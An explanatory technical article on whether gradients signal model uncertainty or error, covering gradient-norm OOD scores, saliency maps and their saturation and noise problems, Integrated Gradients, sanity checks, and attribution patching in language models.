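# Gradient-based interpretability methods and whether gradients indicate model uncertainty or error

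## What a gradient measures, and what uncertainty and error are

A gradient is the slope of a function with many inputs. For each input, it measures how fast the function's value changes when only that input changes slightly. Neural networks learn using gradients. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the desired output, backpropagation computes how the loss would change with each weight, and an optimiser then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

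Researchers also compute gradients after training. Some use them to explain a prediction by finding the pixels or words to which it is most sensitive. Others treat the size of a gradient, or its change over the course of training, as a sign that a model is uncertain or wrong. The intuition is that a network needs little adjustment to fit an example it has learned well, so a large gradient should point to something it has not learned. However, computing this gradient requires knowing the correct answer, and being uncertain is different from being wrong.

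### From an input to a gradient

Many of these methods work on classifiers, networks that assign an input to one of C classes. The body of the network turns the input into a feature vector h, the activations that enter the last layer. The last layer multiplies h by a matrix of weights W, adds a constant b for each class, and so produces one raw score per class:

z = Wh + b

These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

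pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The class with the highest probability is the prediction. To train the network one also needs a target t, a second list of C numbers that sum to one. When the label is known, t has a 1 in the place of the correct class and a 0 everywhere else, which people in the field call a one-hot target. The cross-entropy loss compares the target with the probabilities:

L = −Σₖ tₖ log pₖ

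When the target is one-hot, only the term for the correct class remains, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to that class. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.90 and 2.66 when it is 0.07.

An input gradient is the derivative of an output or a loss with respect to the input. It describes how that output or loss would respond to a small change in the image or sentence, and it has one entry per pixel or, for text, one per coordinate of the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words and pieces of words). A parameter gradient is the derivative with respect to the model's weights, so it describes the effect of slightly changing the model instead. It has one entry per weight, and a language model can have billions. Both gradients are local, meaning that they give the slope at the current input and weights and may not predict the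 effect of a large change.

A gradient norm reduces these entries to one number. The L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives the largest entries more weight.

### Four choices behind every gradient score

"The gradient norm" is not yet a definite quantity. Whoever proposes a gradient score has made four choices, sometimes without much discussion.

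Researchers who compute a gradient score choose what to differentiate (a logit, a probability or a loss) and what to differentiate it with respect to (the input, all the weights, or the weights of one layer). A loss requires a label, and because the true label is unknown at test time, they use a substitute. They also choose which norm to use to summarise the gradient and, if they try several labels, how to average the results.

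The problem of the missing label came up early in active learning, where a program selects unlabelled examples for people to label next. *Deep Active Learning for Sequence Labeling Based on Diversity and Uncertainty in Gradient* (2020) describes two solutions. One takes the expected length of the gradient over all possible classes, and the other treats the model's current prediction as the true label. GradNorm, a method for detecting unfamiliar images, uses a uniform target, which gives each of the C classes the same share, 1/C. For language models, the substitute can be a fixed response. The choice of substitute can reverse the meaning of the score, and the reason is easiest to see in the last layer of a classifier.

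### The gradient at the last layer

Since log pₖ = zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and since the target sums to one, the cross-entropy loss is the same as

L = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − Σₖ tₖzₖ

Differentiating the left-hand term with respect to zₖ gives pₖ, and differentiating the right-hand term gives tₖ. So the derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is just the probability minus the target, pₖ − tₖ. The weight Wₖᵢ affects the loss only by multiplying the feature hᵢ on its way into zₖ, which brings in a factor hᵢ. The whole gradient for the last layer's weights is therefore

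∂L/∂W = (p − t)hᵀ

a table with one row per class and one column per feature, in which every entry is a product of one number from p − t and one from h. When one sums the absolute values, the two factors come apart:

‖∂L/∂W‖₁ = ‖p − t‖₁ · ‖h‖₁

*How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) shows that the output factor simplifies further to 2(1 − pₖ) when the target is one-hot on class k.

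Take a three-class classifier and an input for which ‖h‖₁ = 5, and suppose the model is confident, with p = (0.90, 0.07, 0.03). If the predicted label replaces the true one, t = (1, 0, 0) and the differences p − t are −0.10, 0.07 and 0.03. Their absolute values sum to 0.20, so the gradient norm is 5 × 0.20 = 1.0. With a uniform label, the differences are 0.567, −0.263 and −0.303, their absolute values sum to 1.133, and the norm is 5.67. Now suppose the model is less confident, with p = (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and the same ‖h‖₁.

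| Output probabilities | Norm with predicted label | Norm with uniform label |
|---|---|---|
| Confident: (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | 1.0 | 5.67 |
| Hesitant: (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | 6.0 | 0.83 |

So the substitute label decides whether a large norm means doubt or confidence. The gradient grows as the probabilities move away from certainty if the label is the predicted one, and as they move away from an even spread if the label is uniform. Huang, Geng and Li (2021) show that real networks behave the same way in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*. They plotted last-layer norms for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Familiar images had larger gradients than unfamiliar ones with the uniform label, but smaller gradients with the predicted label, where the two groups overlapped heavily.

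The way the gradients are summarised across labels matters just as much. For the confident output, the L1 norms with each of the three possible labels are 1.0, 9.3 and 9.7. For the hesitant output they are 6.0, 6.5 and 7.5. The plain average is 6.67 in both cases, because the average of 2(1 − pₖ) over all C classes is always 2(1 − 1/C). An even average of the L1 norms therefore reflects only the size of h, not the predicted probabilities. Averaging the gradients before taking the norm gives the uniform-label figures in the table, 5.67 and 0.83. Weighting the norms by the model's own probabilities gives 1.84 for the confident output and 6.55 for the hesitant one, so the value is again higher when the model is less certain.

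The size of the feature vector can also make the gradient norm misleading. If the confident input had ‖h‖₁ = 30 instead of 5, its gradient norm with the predicted label would be 6.0, the same as for the hesitant input, even though the model's probabilities would be unchanged.

Finally, suppose the confident model is wrong and the true class is the second one. With the true label, the differences are 0.90, −0.93 and 0.03, and the norm is 9.3. The gradient is large, as the intuition suggests, but computing it requires knowing that the second class is correct. The norm available at test time uses the predicted label and is still 1.0, the same as if the model had been right.

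Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019) prove the general form of this in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*. The squared L2 norm of the gradient with label y is (Σₖ pₖ² + 1 − 2p_y)‖h‖₂². Because p_y enters with a minus sign, the most probable label always gives the smallest value, so the norm with the predicted label is a lower bound on the norm with the true label. This bound is reasonable for active learning, because an example with a large lower bound is certain to produce a large update once someone labels it. But a small value does not rule out an error, and the model's most confident mistakes all have small values.

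### Uncertainty, error and unfamiliar inputs

A gradient score can be used to measure uncertainty, error, or unfamiliarity, and papers do not always distinguish the three. Uncertainty is a property of the model, either how widely it spreads probability over the answers or how much the answer would vary among the weight settings that fit the training data. Error is a mismatch between a prediction and the truth. Unfamiliarity is how much an input differs from the training data. Misclassification detection means deciding, without the true label, whether a prediction is wrong, and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the training data.

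*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows that an input's unfamiliarity can be a poor guide to whether a model misclassifies it. The paper takes a network that classifies small photographs into ten classes with 93.7% accuracy and makes the test images steadily brighter. Accuracy falls to 80.4% at brightness factor 2, 55.2% at factor 3 and 37.9% at factor 4. A detector that flags every image at factor 2 as unfamiliar may be correct, but it discards about four correct predictions for each error it catches. The unaltered test images count as familiar, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss the 6.3% of them that the network misclassifies. It is also unclear at which factor the images become unfamiliar, whereas it is much easier to determine whether a prediction is wrong, given a labelled test set.

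When an input belongs to a class the model has never seen, every available answer is wrong, but the model may still be confident. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. The network has learned only features that separate cats from dogs. If the airplane happens to share some of those features with one of the animals, the network can assign it to that class with high confidence. It is just as common for a model to be uncertain about a familiar kind of image. When a photograph contains several objects, for example, more than one label may be right, and the model spreads its probability across them.

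Uncertainty has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with more training data, because the question has several possible answers or the image is too blurred for anyone to tell what it shows. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could in principle reduce it. Suppose two settings of the weights fit the training data equally well. For one input, both settings give two classes probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. For another input, one setting gives 0.95 and 0.05, and the other gives 0.05 and 0.95. The average prediction is an even split for both inputs, but the uncertainty is aleatoric for the first, where the settings give the same probabilities, and epistemic for the second, where they give opposite ones.

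Researchers usually measure these uncertainties with entropy, a measure of spread that equals 1 bit for an even split between two classes. The entropy of the average prediction is the total uncertainty. The average of the individual entropies is the aleatoric part, and the remainder is the epistemic part. Both inputs have a total uncertainty of 1 bit. It is all aleatoric for the input on which the settings agree, while for the input on which they disagree, 0.29 bits are aleatoric and 0.71 are epistemic. A single network outputs only one set of probabilities, which is not enough to distinguish the two cases. This is one reason researchers are interested in gradients, which carry some information about how the prediction would change with other weights. Under certain assumptions, the squared norm of a parameter gradient estimates the epistemic part.

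Epistemic uncertainty also differs from unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues point out that as the training set grows without limit, the data determine the weights and epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero everywhere, even for images of airplanes when the training set contains none. Similarly, *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) notes that a linear classifier cannot have high epistemic uncertainty far from its decision boundary, however distant the input is from every training example.

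### How studies measure a detector

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector's score separates positive cases from negative ones, without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two wrong predictions have gradient norms of 6.0 and 1.0, and three correct ones have norms of 0.8, 2.0 and 3.0. The norm of 6.0 is larger than all three correct norms and the norm of 1.0 is larger than only one, so the wrong prediction ranks higher in four of the six pairs and the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. If a score ranks cases backwards, flipping its sign turns an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8. Studies that use the predicted label for OOD detection often do this because the convention there is to give familiar inputs high scores.

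FPR95 is instead the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Lower is better, and random scores would give 95%.

These measures can show the harm done by confusing the targets. Li and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs that deserve several labels with images from classes outside ImageNet, and scores based on the model's output separated the two with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Over 14 image models, the average FPR95 of such scores was above 60%. They also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another and is 96.3% accurate on its own dataset. On a second dataset, SNLI, the FPR95 was above 95%, no better than with random numbers. The SNLI figure needs careful interpretation because SNLI sets the same task with the same three answers. A confident response to one of its sentence pairs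 may well be correct, and a user who cares about errors would want the detector to accept it.

Uncertainty scores do not necessarily identify errors either. When Grünefeld and colleagues used their epistemic estimate to predict whether language models had answered trivia questions correctly, the AUROC was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Because the estimate is approximate, this result does not show that epistemic uncertainty itself is a poor predictor of errors. But a model can be as confident in false answers as in true ones, and then there is little disagreement to detect.

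The choice of target can change which method performs better. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared GradNorm with the simplest score available, the maximum softmax probability, on the same ImageNet network and four sets of unfamiliar images. The softmax score was 27.54% worse on FPR95 when all the ImageNet test images counted as familiar, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones did. The usual scoring penalizes a method for giving a low score to a familiar image that the network got wrong, although most users would welcome the warning.

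### The forward-only baseline

Forward-only baselines are scores that use what the network computes on its way from input to output, without the backward pass that produces gradients. Examples include the maximum softmax probability, the entropy of the output, and the size of the feature vector.

The last-layer formula shows why gradient scores should be compared with scores computed from the forward pass alone. Once the substitute label is fixed, (p − t)hᵀ depends only on p and h, which are both available after the forward pass. With the predicted label, its L1 norm is 2(1 − max p)‖h‖₁, where max p is the maximum softmax probability. Such a score may still combine p and h in a useful way, but it contains no information beyond them. Gradients with respect to the input or to earlier layers also depend on the weights and activations of the layers they are backpropagated through, and only experiments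 can show whether that helps.

Igoe and colleagues compared gradient scores with scores computed only from the output probabilities for OOD detection, using six pairings of three small image datasets. They varied the substitute label, the norm, the order of averaging and the layers, and the mean AUROC of the gradient scores ranged from 0.725 to 0.926. One of these scores, the even average of L1 norms at the last layer, reached 0.850, although by the arithmetic above it ranks inputs by the size of h alone. Two scores computed from the output probabilities did best, at 0.933 and 0.935. Their lead over the best gradient score is small compared with the variation between pairings, so it doesn't establish that forward-only scores are better in general. It does show that the gradient was unnecessary for matching the best gradient score in these tests, which could not be learned from the 0.926 alone.

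Every use of gradients as a sign of uncertainty or error should therefore be judged by whether the gradient does better than a forward-only baseline on the same model, data and target.

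## Saliency maps and the problems of saturation and noise

A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much the prediction depends on it. Most maps start from the input gradient. When the output has levelled off, this gradient can be zero even for a pixel that matters. It can also change erratically between nearly identical images. Both problems make it harder to infer uncertainty or error from a gradient, because a small gradient does not guarantee a stable prediction and a large one may be mostly noise.

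### Computing a saliency map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, begin with a linear classifier. If the logit for class c is wᵀx + b, the size of each weight shows how strongly the corresponding pixel moves the logit. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image x₀ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the input gradient:

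z_c(x) ≈ z_c(x₀) + ∇z_c(x₀)ᵀ(x − x₀)

To make a map, one runs the image through the network, picks a class (usually the predicted one) and backpropagates from its logit to the pixels. This gives three gradient values per pixel, one for each colour channel, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value. The procedure needs a single backward pass.

They also tested whether the maps locate objects. They derived a box around the object from each map, using colour segmentation because a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, and entered the results in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. The error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. The winning system was trained on annotated object positions, whereas theirs was trained only on class labels, so the gradient does carry information about where the evidence lies.

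Multiplying each entry of the gradient by the corresponding input value gives a different map, called gradient times input. For example, if f = 3a + 0.5b, with a = 0.1 and b = 4, the gradient is (3, 0.5), so the output is more sensitive to a. The products are 0.3 and 2.0, so b contributes more to the output of 2.3. The products add up to the output in this linear example, but they need not in a deep network.

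Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in 2017, stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. That layer produces a stack of feature maps Aᵏ, coarse grids that each respond to some pattern in the image. The method averages the gradient of the class logit over all positions of a feature map to get one weight αₖ for it, adds up the weighted feature maps, and sets negative values to zero:

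map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result, enlarged to the size of the image, is a smooth patch of colour over a region. It is easier to read than a map of single pixels, but it can't show fine detail. The weights αₖ are still local slopes.

### When the function has levelled off

Local slopes fail in the simplest possible network. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider one input and one ReLU:

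f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, even though moving x from 0 to 2 changed the output by 1. Because of this problem, called saturation, a map made from the gradient at x = 2 would leave out the only input that could have caused the change.

Integrated Gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues propose, replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a path. The path is a straight line from a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of information, to the actual input x:

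IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With the baseline at 0 and the input at 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the change in the output. For any number of inputs, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). This property is called completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus.

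In practice, one replaces the integral with a sum over m points. In the example, five evenly spaced points ending at x = 2 give slopes of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and an attribution of 0.8. Twenty-five points give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness provides a way to check the approximation, since the attributions should add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline.

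The method has been useful for debugging. When it was applied to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, it gave identical attributions to atoms bonded to different neighbours. The cause was a flaw in the architecture, which had not fully combined the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

Integrated gradients requires a baseline, and the attributions depend on which one is chosen. If the baseline in the example were 1 instead of 0, the output would be the same at both ends of the path and the attribution would be 0. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a near-zero score and also conveys no signal, such as a black image. They warn against relying on the score alone, because someone could imperceptibly alter an image of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero. If that image were the baseline, the attributions would include traces of the alteration.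 For text, they use embeddings of all zeros, which don't correspond to any valid input.

A black baseline also hides dark objects. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is close to zero for any black pixel. As *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out, such pixels therefore never appear on the map, however much the prediction depends on them. Random noise is an alternative baseline, but according to the paper, probably no baseline suits all inputs while staying close to the data.

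Completeness also does not determine how to divide the total among the inputs. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns the entire output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics, which switches the inputs on one at a time in every possible order, assigns one half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference between the two is "somewhat subjective", but they argue that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work produced counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and that other sets of axioms are needed to single out the method.

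### Vanishing gradients mistaken for robustness

Saturation once misled researchers about classifiers' vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. Many methods for finding these alterations rely on the input gradient, so a network with tiny gradients can appear to resist them.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2016. The method trains a first network with its logits divided by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. It then trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature, and T is set back to 1 when the second network is used. Suppose the second network gives one of two classes a probability of 0.993 at T = 20. The logits divided by 20 differ by 5, so the logits differ by 100. At T = 1, the probability of the other class is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.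 If the predicted class is used as the label, both entries of p − t, the loss gradient at the logits, are practically zero. The input gradient of the loss therefore vanishes too, whatever factors the backward pass multiplies these entries by.

In the original tests, distillation cut the success rate of adversarial examples on one network from about 95% to below 0.5%. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner refuted the claim of robustness by finding adversarial examples for both distilled and ordinary networks with a 100% success rate. Small changes to an input could still move it across a class boundary, and only the gradient of the saturated output had disappeared. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on missing or uninformative gradients. Their attacks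 defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

Saturation affects gradient-based uncertainty scores in the same way. Scaling up the logits leaves every predicted class unchanged but can shrink a loss gradient by many orders of magnitude, so a small gradient norm may reflect a saturated softmax rather than strong evidence for the prediction.

### Why maps look noisy

Plain gradient maps of photographs often look like scattered dots, partly because a ReLU network consists of many linear pieces. The gradient is constant within each piece but jumps at the borders, and a deep network can have many borders between two images that look the same to a person.

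*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi et al., 2017) studied how depth affects these jumps by measuring the correlation between gradients at different inputs in untrained networks with random weights. In a plain feedforward network, the correlation falls as 1/2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers. A ReLU unit with random weights is active for about half of all inputs, and for both of two unrelated inputs about a quarter of the time. So at each layer, only about half of the units that pass back one input's gradient also pass back the other's, which halves the correlation.

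Residual networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output so the gradient can bypass the layer. With batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, the correlation between these networks' gradients falls only as 1/√L, where L is the network's depth.

| Layers | Plain network, 1/2ᴸ | Residual network, 1/√L |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.14 |

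These are rates of decay, so only the orders of magnitude matter. At 50 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues could not distinguish the plain network's gradients from white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated, while the residual network's gradients still had some structure. They were concerned that such noisy gradients make training difficult. The theory describes untrained networks, so it explains how depth can produce noise but does not predict how noisy a trained classifier's map will be.

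SmoothGrad, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues proposed in 2017, reduces noise in the saliency map by averaging the maps computed for many copies of the image, each with different random Gaussian noise added. They recommended noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond about 50 copies. Averaging signed gradients estimates the gradient of a blurred version of the network, whose output at each point is the average over the surrounding region. The map is cleaner partly because it describes a smoother function than the one that made the prediction.

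Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input also does little for saturation unless the noise is large. In the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the gradient is 1 for noisy copies below 1 and zero for those above. With a standard deviation of 0.5, only 2.3% of the copies fall below 1, so the average gradient is 0.023. Integrated Gradients includes the nonzero gradients because its path from the baseline to the input has to cross the region below 1.

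### Tests of whether a map reflects the model

A clean map may still describe the network poorly. A common check is to alter the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the class score drops. But the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score could fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no empirical test that separated the effects of unnatural images, a badly behaved model and a bad attribution method.

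Adebayo and colleagues argue in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that a map meant to explain what a network has learned should at least change when that learning is destroyed. Their parameter test replaces the trained weights with random ones, either layer by layer until all are random or in one layer at a time, and compares the maps before and after. Their data test trains the same architecture on shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels. They measure similarity with rank correlation and with measures of visual structure.

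The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which alters the backward pass so that only positive gradients get through each ReLU, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, describes both as independent of the model's parameters and training data. Such methods behave much like edge detectors, so they can produce sharp outlines of an object, which a viewer who knows what the object is will find convincing.

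Two replies in 2021 qualified the result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* confirmed that methods that leave the backward pass unmodified are sensitive to random weights, but found that the outcome depended on how the weights were randomised. It also suggested that random weights may make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. If so, some maps change because they have become noisier, and that change is weaker evidence that the original map showed what the network had learned.

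*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned the images used in earlier sanity checks. In an ordinary photograph with one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond most strongly to that object, so similar maps prove little about the saliency method. The paper therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and compared a network trained to name the digit with one trained to name the shape. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted whichever object determined the label, and its maps for the random network looked different. Both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

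The randomisation test is therefore best treated as a minimum requirement, and only for the kind of images on which someone has run it. A map can pass it easily, since even meaningless numbers computed from the weights would change when the weights did. All these tests measure whether a map reflects the model, and a map that does so perfectly may still not show whether the prediction is wrong.

### Two networks with the same predictions and different maps

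Srinivas and Fleuret raised a more basic objection in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2021). Take any differentiable function g(x) and add it to every logit. The probabilities stay the same, but the gradients of the logits do not:

exp(zₖ + g) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + g) = eᵍ exp(zₖ) / (eᵍ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = pₖ

∇(zₖ + g) = ∇zₖ + ∇g

Suppose a classifier with two input pixels, a and b, has the logits 2a and 0, so b has no effect on its decision. Adding 100b to both logits gives 2a + 100b and 100b. The classifier still makes the same predictions with the same confidence on every image, but the gradient of the first logit is now (2, 100), and a saliency map would show b as fifty times as important as a. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not penalize a term added to both logits, however large that term is.

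This affects the choice of what to differentiate. Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits to probabilities in a related experiment, in which they generated images that maximise a class, because a probability can also rise when the other logits fall. The gradient of the log-probability is immune to the shift, as one can see by writing it as a weighted sum of differences:

∇log pₖ = Σⱼ pⱼ(∇zₖ − ∇zⱼ)

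But as pₖ approaches 1, all the weight shifts to the term j = k, which is zero, so the gradient saturates. Using the difference between two logits avoids both problems, because g cancels and no softmax is involved, but it requires choosing a class to compare with the prediction.

The argument proves that logit gradients are not guaranteed to be informative, but not that they are uninformative in networks trained in the usual way, where nobody has added an arbitrary g and the maps often highlight the object. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret treat the logits as an implicit model of what images of each class look like, and suggest that the gradients are structured to the extent that this model matches the real distribution of images. When they trained networks to improve the match, the maps became clearer and more accurate by their measures, and when they worsened it, the maps deteriorated.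 If they are right, a clear map may show what is typical of a class instead of what led the network to predict it over another.

### Attribution patching in language models

Nobody knows the correct saliency map for a photograph. But researchers who study the internal workings of language models can change a component and measure the effect, so they can check a gradient against the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

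The exact method is activation patching, which uses two prompts, such as one that mentions Barcelona and asks for the country and another that mentions Beijing instead. While the model processes the first prompt, the researcher replaces the activation a of a single component with its activation a′ from the second prompt, lets the later layers run, and records how much the score M for the answer "Spain" changes. The component may be a neuron or an attention head, a unit that copies information from one position in the text to another. Each component needs its own run, and on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, *AtP*, 2024).

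Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass:

exact effect: M(a′) − M(a)

estimate: (a′ − a) · ∇ₐM(a)

The estimate has the same form as gradient times input, with the second prompt as the baseline. It assumes that the slope at a stays the same all the way to a′, so it fails where the model saturates. Kramár and colleagues found that this often happens in attention.

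At each position in a text, an attention head computes a score for every position it can read from, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Suppose one position's score is 6 higher than that of its only competitor. Its weight is then 0.998, and the slope of the weight with respect to the score is 0.0025. If a patch lowers the score by 8, the weight falls to 0.12, a change of 0.88, and the head now reads mostly from the competitor. The linear estimate of that change, based on the gradient, is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, about 45 times too small.

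Cancellation causes a different kind of error. A component may affect the answer directly and also have an opposite effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

Both errors produce false negatives, components that matter but receive low scores. Kramár and colleagues consider these more harmful than false positives. A researcher can find false positives by checking the highest-scoring components with exact patching, but never checks the low-scoring ones.

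Their improved method, AtP*, corrects each error separately. For attention, it recomputes the softmax exactly with the patched values and uses the gradient only for the steps after it, which adds less computation than two forward passes. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching already found the important components with less computation than the other approximate methods, and AtP* improved on it. On the factual prompt about cities, most of the gain for attention components came from the exact softmax. The correction for cancellation requires one backward pass per layer and helps less when results are averaged over many prompts, because the cancellations tend to be specific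 to individual prompts.

One can also estimate what the method has missed by patching random subsets of the low-scoring components together and deriving a statistical upper limit on the effect of any one of them. This check is approximate because it assumes that the effects of separate components roughly add up.

### Measuring and correcting the error

Exact recomputation of the softmax covers only the first step after the patched component. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error arises further on, in the rest of the network. They write the exact effect as a Taylor series, with δ = a′ − a:

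M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. The first term is attribution patching and the second is the leading error. Computing H in full would be impossible for a large model, but the product Hδ takes only one more backward pass. In three families of models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times greater than that of the patched neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based only on the neuron's curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

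Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. In indirect-object identification (IOI), the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. In the factual task it must complete a fact, and in the greater-than task it must supply a later year. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest exact effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The correction can also divide the patch into several smaller steps.

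| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, 1 step | Corrected, 5 steps | Integrated Gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, greater-than | 7.41 | 0.62 | not run | not run |
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | too costly |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
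| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | too costly |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |

The correction works well on most of the name and year tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B it removes 82% of the error on IOI, where Integrated Gradients would have taken about 25 GPU-days. A single step can overshoot when the patch is large, as it does for Pythia on IOI. The correction works much less well on the factual tasks, where errors are still 32% to 64% after five steps.

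Curvature may not fully explain these remaining errors. Integrated Gradients along the path from a to a′ should converge on the exact effect as the number of steps grows, because it satisfies completeness. But on IOI with Pythia, its error was 17.26% with 10 steps and about 18.5% with 35. Either the function is too irregular for 35 steps to approximate the integral accurately, or part of the measured discrepancy comes from something other than the linear approximation.

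How much such errors matter depends on how the researcher uses the scores. On IOI with GPT-2, attribution patching placed 19 of the 20 most important attention heads in its own top 20. The missing head ranked 7th by exact effect but 27th by attribution patching, because the gradient underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The second-order correction moved it up to 12th and recovered all 20 heads. The gradient worked well here for drawing up a shortlist, but its scores for individual components were less reliable.

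Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to predict which estimates are unreliable. Their reliability score divides the size of this term, ½ δᵀHδ, by the size of the first-order estimate. On Pythia-410M, the score detected relative errors above 50% with an AUROC of 0.70. At the recommended threshold it caught 89% of these errors, but only 36% of the components it flagged had such an error. Excluding the components with the smallest patches or the smallest true effects raised the AUROC above 0.97. This is a rare case in which a derivative indicates an error, but the error is in the first-order estimate, and detecting it required a second derivative.

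Exact patching, used sparingly, provides information with less computation. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that attribution patching's errors follow patterns. In an example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. On a single prompt, many components' errors had the same sign, and a component tended to repeat its error on other prompts of the same task. Their method measures a small sample of components exactly and adds the sample's median error to all the estimates it has not checked. It uses the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

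On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. The reduction was larger for a component's average effect over many prompts. On factual completion, calibrating on earlier prompts reduced that error by 75% to 79% without any exact measurements on the new prompts. According to the paper's projections, the calibration saves more computing time than it takes only in analyses of a few thousand prompts or more. It also requires a representative sample, because measuring only components with large estimates can make the corrected estimates less accurate than the uncorrected ones.

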